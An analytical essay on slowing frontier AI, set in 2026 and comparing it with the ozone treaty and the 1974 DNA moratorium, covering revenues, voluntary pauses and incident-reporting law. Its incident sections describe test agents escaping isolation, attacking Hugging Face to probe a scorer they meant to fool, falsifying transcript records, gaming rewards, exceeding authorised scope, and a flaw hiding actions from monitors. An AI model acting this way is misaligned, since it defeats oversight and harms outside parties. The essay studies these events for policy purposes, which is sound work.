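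Chip controls do less to stop people from running a model than from training one. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the performance of the best models within a year.

### What could replace a frontier model

A substitute for advanced AI would have to provide most of what people want from it and remove at least one serious danger, such as help for attackers or loss of human control over the system. There are three main candidates.

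Narrow AI systems do one kind of task. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is good evidence that they can be extremely valuable without being able to write software or make plans. Hausenloy and colleagues would let companies build narrow AI freely while one international laboratory did all the most advanced work. This would remove most of the danger of losing control of AI but not the danger of misuse, because a tool for designing medicines may also help someone design poisons. Narrow systems would also provide only part of the benefit of more general AI. AlphaFold's developers had a well-defined problem and a large public collection of known protein structures for training, while most office work is not well defined and has no comparable data.

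Non-agentic systems answer questions but do not act. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate its own uncertainty without pursuing goals in the world. It could keep much of AI's value for research and judge whether another AI system's proposed action is dangerous. A system without goals would have no reason to resist a shutdown. But people could misuse its answers, and a programmer could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the reply.

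The case for safer AI architectures is still mainly theoretical. Hausenloy and colleagues conceded in 2023 that there was little empirical evidence for them and that they would carry a "safety tax", meaning they would perform worse than unsafe systems. Searching for them could even do harm, because a method that gets the same ability out of a smaller opaque model might, if it leaked, make the largest models stronger.

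Demand is also moving towards agents. *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026) reports that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, is driving customers' spending as agents take on longer tasks. According to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026), the company eventually wants to run millions of copies of Claude at once on weeks-long assignments. A developer whose system only answered questions would give up the part of the market that developers most want.

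The third candidate is a cheaper general model that stays below some threshold of danger. It is the easiest to supply because companies already sell such models and much everyday work needs nothing better. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that open models handled more than half of the text traffic on Vercel, a platform for software developers, in August 2026, up from 13 percent in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending on the platform, so customers apparently pay for stronger models when the work justifies the price. In October, OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Terra for high-volume jobs such as processing invoices, at half the price of two other OpenAI models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

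A ceiling on AI capability would not remove dangers that models below it already pose. Researchers at Epoch AI used Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models at cyber tasks, so a ceiling set at their level would not have prevented these attacks.

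OpenAI provided a small example of this kind of substitution in September 2026, when it released GPT-6.1 Sol just after withholding a stronger model. The example proves little, because OpenAI had only postponed the stronger model and its competitors had accepted no similar limit. Customers also could not choose between the two models, so their use of Sol does not show whether they would have paid for more capability.

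More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the September quarter came from models less than six months old, so customers seem unlikely to accept older models as substitutes. They might be content with older ones, though, if nobody sold anything newer. Only a limit that applied to every developer would show whether that is true.

A limit on AI capability would hurt the leading developers in a way that the ozone treaty did not hurt DuPont. DuPont expected little competition in substitutes for CFCs, but many AI rivals could reach the limit within months and compete on price. Moonshot already sells Kimi K3.1 Pro for half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

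### How much the developers stand to lose

DuPont could stop making CFCs and remain much the same company. OpenAI and Anthropic have almost nothing else to sell.

| Company and product | Period | Revenue from the product | Share of company revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont, CFCs | 1988, full year | about $600 million | about 2 percent |
| OpenAI, AI | July to September 2026 | about $10 billion | nearly all |
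| Anthropic, AI | July to September 2026 | about $17 billion | nearly all |

OpenAI's figure comes from an unnamed person quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. According to the same article, the two companies have historically counted revenue differently. Anthropic's figure comes from its own filings. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* puts its revenue through September at $33.24 billion, compared with $4.59 billion in all of 2025. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $600 million in a little over three days, or about nine days if DuPont's sales are adjusted for inflation.

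Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* reports that OpenAI told investors its annualised revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of September, while another report put it at $70 billion. The lower figure is more plausible, because the higher one would mean that OpenAI earned nearly $6 billion of the quarter's $10 billion in revenue in September alone.

The companies could also lose revenue more easily than they could cut costs. Anthropic has agreed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, almost all for computing, or about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. Franzen explains that it may have to pay for capacity it does not use, while many of its customers have made no long-term commitment. A developer that paused alone could therefore lose customers quickly and still have to pay for the computing it had agreed to buy or lease.

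Google and Meta are closer to DuPont's position because they have large businesses outside AI. But Google, like Amazon, also owns shares in Anthropic, supplies it and resells its models, so a limit on frontier AI would cost Google money in several ways.

AI companies can resist some commercial pressure. Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, which limits outside investors' power to demand faster growth. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that the company has delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. When its shares began trading in November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The founders'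 votes make that promise more believable, but the company still owes the same amount for computing.

### Why developers ask for regulation

Some developers supported regulation in 2026 despite these stakes. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety rules. The same month Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier", which meant admitting outside evaluators and coordinating the speed of development. The companies may be worried about what they are building, or they may want rules that protect them from competitors.

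Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale gives some support to each reading. According to Yeni Şafak, the company warned investors that its precautions might let less cautious rivals improve their models faster. A company would want competitors to adopt the same precautions whether it sincerely wanted them or cared only about its market share. The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but slow down only if the whole industry does. He also reports the company's claim that it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to build better AI.

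When Anthropic accepts evaluators on its own, it takes on a burden that its rivals can avoid, which is modest evidence that its concern is real. The case that the companies have commercial motives would be stronger if they backed costly rules for open-weight models while resisting limits on their own models. So far the American government's approach has, if anything, favoured their open rivals. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber reviews of certain closed models but apparently does not cover open ones.

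DuPont's motives were also mixed, but its support helped produce a useful treaty. However, DuPont eventually accepted an end to CFCs, while the AI developers have asked for evaluation and a slower pace, which would let them keep selling more capable models.

### Whether capability is the product

Some critics think the comparison with the Montreal Protocol fails because a safe substitute for a highly capable AI model would be a worse product. Manufacturers could replace CFCs with another gas and still sell refrigerators that kept food cold. AI customers, however, pay for capability, and the same capability creates the danger. Anthropic calls its way of charging "pay-for-intelligence", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

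CFCs posed a problem similar to that of advanced AI, because the stability that made them useful also made them dangerous. Chemists found that refrigerants could be less stable and still work. HFC-134a, for example, contains no chlorine, and its hydrogen atoms allow hydroxyl to break it down in the lower atmosphere. AI customers may not need every capability either, since a company that uses a model to process invoices does not need it to be able to carry out cyberattacks.

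The reply works well for routine office tasks but poorly for cybersecurity, where finding a flaw to repair takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. During the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, considers this overstated because hospitals, unlike criminals, cannot change tactics in a week.

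Governments could treat such capabilities like the "essential" uses of CFCs and allow them only for people who show a need and have no alternative. That could work for a closed model, whose developer decides who gets access, but not for an open-weight model with the same capabilities. Regulators would also have to decide which models are dangerous enough to restrict. Chemists could calculate an ozone-depleting potential for each gas, but nobody has an equally reliable measure of an AI model's danger.

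## Self-restraint by AI researchers and companies

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their own work, although they had far more revenue at stake than DuPont did in 1988. By then AI researchers had been calling for restraint for almost a decade.

### Principles and letters, 2017 to 2025

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, invited AI researchers and executives to Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. The attendees drew up the *Asilomar AI Principles*, a list of 23 statements, each supported by at least 90 percent of them. One principle was that developers should cooperate so that competition would not lead them to cut corners on safety. Thousands of people signed the list, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, and California's legislature endorsed it in 2018. The list did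 not include any experiments that anyone should stop, so a company could accept it without changing its plans.

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute published a letter with a much more specific request. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for a pause that outsiders could verify, and for governments to impose one if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. No leading developer paused in response, and in July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

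The 2023 letter is the closest counterpart in AI to the one Paul Berg's committee published in 1974, because it covered defined experiments for a short period. But Berg and his colleagues gave up experiments they could have done themselves, and other researchers needed their materials. Most of the people who signed the 2023 letter were not training large models and had nothing to withhold from those who were.

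The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 called for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build such systems safely, and strong public support for doing so. More than 100,000 people signed, but again not the heads of the leading developers, whose companies had already declined a six-month pause. No government adopted the ban.

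### The employees' letter of July 2026

The people building the most capable models made their own collective appeal on 28 July 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. A first-day copy of the list, preserved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatures, nearly a quarter of them anonymous. The total passed 1,200 the next day, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

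These signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and legal tools for slowing AI development, in case the world needed them. They did not ask one another to stop the work, although they could have stopped it. They explained that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In a statement that Zvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI endorsed the letter but wrote only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

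### What the companies halted in 2026

Both companies had by then stopped some work without waiting for such tools. The table lists the main steps each took that year.

| When | Step | Reason given | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic discards part of a training run | The model was learning to game its rewards | Three days of training |
| April | Anthropic freezes changes to its training environments | Flaws were outpacing checks | About a month |
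| July–August | OpenAI pauses some training of its latest models | The Hugging Face attack and the cyber abilities of a new model, Astra | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run |
| July–August | Anthropic halts cyber evaluations and some training environments | Its models had broken into real systems during tests | Up to several weeks |
| September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | A research model had reached the internet | 11 days |
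| September | OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | The model strayed beyond its authorised tasks in tests | Beyond the planned October release |
| November | Anthropic delays training its next model | It wanted better security and alignment first | At least six weeks |

The August pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the pause applied to the latest models intended for release, while smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI also stopped research runs in which its models could execute code or reach the internet, and restored them case by case. It reported "great cost and delays" without giving a total, but estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing as the activity it monitors.

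OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). *Path to Astra* also reports that, in tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding computer systems instead of solving their assigned problem, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI ran the tests itself and credits research that began long before the pause, so the pause can explain only part of the improvement. The improvement did not carry over reliably to the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI shelved its release weeks later because the model did not consistently stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

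During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement acknowledging that the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

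Anthropic's pauses were also partial. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by 31 August the company had resumed cyber evaluations and most reinforcement learning, though some high-risk environments were still awaiting manual review. During the April freeze, Anthropic had flagged problems in more than 10 percent of its training environments and removed those environments until staff fixed them. That spring it had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, privacy and reliability, and stopped work on most new features.

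The November delay affected pretraining, the earlier and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company wanted more time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, but dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. Amodei said the delay would continue past January if the company was not satisfied with its security by then.

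### Pledges made and withdrawn

Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company rolled back this promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This removed the promise where it would have mattered most, because a company has the strongest commercial reason to take risks when it is level with its rivals.

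After dropping the pledge, Anthropic held back more work than it is known to have held back before. This is some evidence that its managers take the danger seriously without a written rule. But the old policy gave outsiders a standard to hold the company to, and without it the managers can decide case by case.

In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry would jointly control the pace of development, and the United States would seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its limits on chip exports. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised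 to match Anthropic's commitment, but none of the companies set a speed or a date.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord is voluntary. It gives companies ways to notice danger but does not require them to slow down if they find it. Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

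In November, Pachocki proposed firmer limits, suggesting that companies agree not to pass certain thresholds until researchers could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, do Rosario (2026) reports that one measure would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20, and one that gives it 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10. A limit on perplexity would forbid training models to predict text too well. But reinforcement learning can make a model better at tasks without improving its predictions, which may be why Pachocki wanted other measurements too. Altman endorsed the idea, though Pachocki had not specified a limit or a starting date.

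In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for legislation covering risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improving AI, and the overall pace of development. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, in the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, he wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build its successor. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait. If a company finished a frontier model every 120 days, 14 days would be about an eighth of the cycle, and 60 to 90 days would be half to three-quarters. During the wait, the company could still use older models for any research and the new one for safety work.

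The Democrats' victory in the November elections makes a law more likely to reach a vote, but Trump could still veto it.

### Compared with the 1974 moratorium

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | AI companies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to agree | Researchers in a small field, after a request from eleven colleagues | Each company's managers, acting alone |
| Cost of waiting | Delayed experiments and publications | Part of a short lead over rivals, plus staff and computing |
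| Rivals' ability to continue | Limited, since many needed the signers' materials | Almost complete |
| Funders | NIH welcomed the pause | Investors accepted short delays |
| Scope | Two types of experiment, in every laboratory | Selected training, testing or releases in one company |
| End | After an international meeting, seven months later | When the company was satisfied |
| Verification | No inspections, but publication would expose a breach | Mostly the company's word, with some outside review |

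The biologists' moratorium and the AI pauses both stopped only a narrow range of work. The larger difference is that Berg's committee asked everyone to stop the same experiments, whereas when an AI company paused, its competitors could keep advancing. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause. It also released two models on 9 November, in the month it had meant to begin pretraining the next one.

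Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and about an eighth to a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese developers. Anthropic can recover some of this by continuing smaller experiments. Biologists who paused recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 also risked losing discoveries, but their closest competitors had mostly agreed to wait too.

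Funders did little to hinder the AI pauses. Investors bought $81.3 billion of Anthropic's shares in November even though its prospectus had disclosed the training delay. The share price rose about 7 percent on the day of Amodei's second essay, although index funds also had to buy the shares that day. Investors may be less patient with a delay that reduces sales. No investor had the influence over all competing AI developers that NIH had over laboratories in 1974.

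An AI pause is also easier to fake. Unlike a biologist, who had to publish an experiment to benefit from it, a company can train a model in secret and profit from it later without revealing when the work began. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November schedule or will see the day training starts, but accepts that the company did move something on its schedule, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, who could eventually check such claims if they have access to training schedules and permission to publish their findings.

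### Whether the pauses were responses to incidents

The companies' pauses over the summer seem closer to aviation reform than to the 1974 recombinant DNA moratorium, because it appears they stopped only after something had gone wrong. OpenAI stopped after the Hugging Face attack and again after a research model got online. Anthropic began checking its old evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that attack, and found an April break-in that had gone undetected for about three months, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for the same kind of failure, whereas United's 1974 warning about the approach to Dulles never reached TWA's pilots.

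The year's other measures fit the comparison with accident investigation less well. OpenAI slowed work on Astra, which had played no part in the attack, because of the capabilities its evaluations suggested. It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Anthropic's measures in February and April came before anyone had discovered the break-ins. Acting on test results is closer to aircraft certification. It counts as precaution even when the tests reveal real misbehaviour, because the aim is to prevent more serious harm outside the tests.

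The November delay is harder to classify. Amodei wrote that the delay was not due to any incident or credible concern that one had occurred. But in August Anthropic had written that the July incidents made better security more urgent than it had believed. The incidents probably influenced the standard the company later decided it had not met, even if none of them directly triggered the delay.

The 1974 moratorium remains unusual because the biologists stopped even though there had been no accident or worrying test result. No leading AI company has yet paused on theoretical grounds alone.

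### Is restraint possible, or only brief and partial?

Amodei thinks companies can encourage restraint by example. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a developer adopts a safer practice and attracts employees and customers who value it, which gives rivals a reason to copy it. Altman's quick promise to match Anthropic on evaluators is consistent with this. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, argued that the November announcement was more than a delay because Anthropic was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety, which is a sacrifice. Zvi had read Anthropic's prospectus as a promise to slow down only if the whole industry did. The delay is at least a partial counterexample, since Anthropic did not require any rival to match it.

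Critics doubt that voluntary steps will go far enough. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge called OpenAI's August announcement "the case for safety by press release", as quoted by the technology site tbreak. Zvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and he considers even the company's best practices woefully inadequate.

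Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to make AI safe. Voluntary delays could make a real difference if a few months of extra work at each stage is enough, but if Lifland is right, six weeks is only about 4 percent of even a three-year slowdown.

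Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which no company should be willing to stop alone. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic each did stop, probably because a short pause can benefit the company that takes it. An AI agent that escapes may damage its maker's systems or expose the company to lawsuits, and the company benefits most from the most urgent repairs.

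Suppose the first week of a pause is worth 10 units to the company, each later week is worth half as much as the one before, and the company loses 2 units for every week of delay. The third week is worth 2.5 units and the fourth only 1.25, so the company should resume after three weeks. If the benefit to everyone is eight times as large, the pause should last six weeks. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a company can sincerely choose to pause and still resume too early. For the longer pause to happen, either rivals would have to stop too, so that the company loses less by waiting, or a regulator would have to require it.

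## Evidence, incident reporting and time to respond in AI

A regulator would have to justify making AI companies pause for longer than they would choose to. Officials who phased out CFCs could point to measured ozone losses and the chemistry that explained them. The case that AI could cause a catastrophe, such as people permanently losing control of it, rests on theoretical arguments, laboratory tests and, since 2026, some serious incidents.

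### Theory and laboratory tests

The theoretical argument starts with how developers train AI. They reward a model for good results, so they cannot be sure what goal it has learned. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more information, access and computing power, and harder to reach after a shutdown. A model with an unintended goal would therefore tend to gather resources and resist correction. If it was much better than people at planning and hacking, it might succeed.

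Molina and Rowland could calculate how long CFCs would last and roughly how much chlorine they would release, but nobody can yet calculate how capable a model must be before this argument applies to it, or how often training produces such a goal. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject the view that AI is a separate, highly autonomous species. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools.

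Laboratory tests show what models do, but the results depend heavily on the test. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, in a simulated network. Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In OpenAI's own earlier tests, Sol had often attacked the surrounding systems and Astra never had. Both results may be right, because the tests differed, but neither reliably predicts how Astra would behave in a new setting.

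### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack but not to break into another company's servers. Some agents did break into another company's servers, and most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The company had reduced its safeguards to measure what the models could do.

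Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline, but all of them could use a shared service for installing software, and some found ways to leave one another messages and reach the internet through it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them.

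Much of the trouble came from tasks the agents could not solve. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. However, they had read the paper describing the test and wrongly expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. Most attacked Hugging Face to learn more about the scorer so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their results.

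The agents first ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and lost access two days later. They obtained some private data and later gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's security alerts picked up the activity on 19 July. The company connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

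In their recorded reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. Even so, of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in. Some also risked failing their own tasks, or ended their runs early, to gather information for the others. About 7 percent of the transcripts contain falsified records, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the falsifications the investigators found were small tests. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary for Redwood, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They were trying to fool the scorer, but the same methods would also mislead a human reading the transcripts.

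### How much the attack shows about larger harms

The attack supports one part of the theoretical argument, because agents with the narrow goal of passing a test sought credentials, access and information well beyond what anyone had given them. It does not show that they sought power for its own sake, or that they would have done something much worse. METR and Redwood had agreed with OpenAI not to investigate whether the agents would cause more severe harm in other circumstances, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, or how the behaviour arose in training.

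OpenAI examined the training and found that unauthorised communication and probing of its systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. Training had also rewarded some of the probing. This suggests that training contributed to the behaviour, but a rising trend does not establish the cause. A better test would be to remove part of the training data, train the model again and see whether the behaviour changes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has proposed such experiments, along with staff interviews and the right to run every model involved.

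The investigators had much less access than that. They spent six days at OpenAI, could not run the main model, and relied on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they wrote that it had removed nothing important without a note saying so. They also admitted that they made some editorial decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. The National Transportation Safety Board does not face this problem, because airlines cannot refuse its investigations.

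Some critics object to the dramatic accounts of the incident. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* that basic engineering practice would have prevented it, and that talk of autonomous machines lets OpenAI escape blame. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, criticises descriptions of the agents as a civilisation or a conspiracy. Marcus is usually sceptical of claims about AI's power, but he writes in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that people were right to be concerned.

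Khlaaf is largely right about how the agents got out. Someone at OpenAI had noticed the messages and the internet access in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand their significance. They had the service rebuilt, which happened to erase the message board, and the agents set up a new one by 8 July. But poor engineering does not explain why so many agents attacked another company once they could. OpenAI's agents reached the internet again in September, after the company had tightened its controls. Either isolating such agents is harder than Khlaaf suggests, or a leading developer was still failing to do it after a public embarrassment. Both possibilities are worrying, whether or not an AI can want anything.

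Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, draws a much more alarming conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She judges the incident to be more than halfway from the kinds of cheating that developers had reported six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Within another six months, or by about the end of February 2027, she expects AI agents to be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She reasons that such an operation could draw in newer models, weaken the monitoring and gradually gain control of the company's research.

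Her "halfway" is an impression, since there is no scale to measure it on, and one large jump in six months does not mean another will follow. The agents also made little effort to hide from people. But she makes a fair point that agents that did try to hide might leave no similar evidence to serve as a warning.

### Expert panels with no limits to adjust

Governments have set up two international assessments of evidence like this. Thirty nations at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, England, commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which covers the risks of general-purpose AI and ways of reducing them. Yoshua Bengio led 96 experts in writing the first edition, which appeared in January 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report*, an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. They published an update that October, and a second edition followed in 2026.

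The United Nations General Assembly created the other body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, on 26 August 2025. Its 40 members come from every region and serve for three years in a personal capacity. The panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes its mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political", which means recording where scientists agree and disagree. Governments received the report at a meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and the panel plans a fuller report for 2027, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The agents broke into Hugging Face four days after the meeting ended, so the panel's first full assessment of the attack may come a year or more later.

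The Montreal Protocol's panels do not recommend policy either, but their findings matter because the treaty has a procedure for using them to tighten binding limits. Governments can discuss the UN panel's findings on AI in Geneva, but they have no international limits to tighten, because no treaty restricts how capable an AI model may be or how fast developers may advance.

This puts AI roughly where ozone was between 1977 and 1985, when a UN committee regularly assessed the science but governments had not agreed to any cuts. The lack of limits may also make the assessments worse. Companies shared what they knew with the ozone treaty's technology panel because cuts were coming. AI developers face no comparable limits, and neither AI body can force them to hand over test results.

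### What companies must report

Developers usually learn of an AI failure long before governments do, and mandatory reporting is meant to shorten that delay. But California's reporting law apparently did not require a report of the best-known AI incident of 2026. An official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The Institute for Law & AI reviewed similar laws in California, New York and Illinois and found it "far from clear" whether any of them would have required one.

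California's law, SB 53, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* gives the limit as 24 hours if there is an imminent public threat. But the law counts losing control of a model as critical only if it kills or injures someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception reveals a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether the falsified transcripts qualify.

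The report can be brief, but it must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. Officials can share the report with the governor, legislators and federal agencies, but it is exempt from the state's public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Large developers must also regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. OpenAI once opposed the law but has since asked California to toughen it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

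Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, but its requirement to report incidents within 72 hours does not take effect until 1 January 2027. In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office. The AI Act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, which could exclude an internal model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

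The larger gap is in reporting near misses, since these laws mostly require reports only after serious harm. The attack in July came about six weeks after the first signs that OpenAI's staff noticed in May, and about the same time passed between United's near miss and the TWA crash.

### A confidential system modelled on aviation's

In *AI needs the equivalent of the ‘black box’ in aviation*, Murdick and Vogel (2025) proposed combining mandatory reports of high-risk incidents with a confidential, non-punitive system for everything else. In August 2026 an alliance of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, published a draft of a similar system, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model.

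Under the draft proposal, members would report unauthorised access to other people's systems, breaches of confidential information and certain near misses. They would file a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and describe their repairs within 90 days. A company could not avoid reporting by saying that its agent had believed it was in a simulation. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) notes that the draft offers no legal protection to companies that disclose damaging details.

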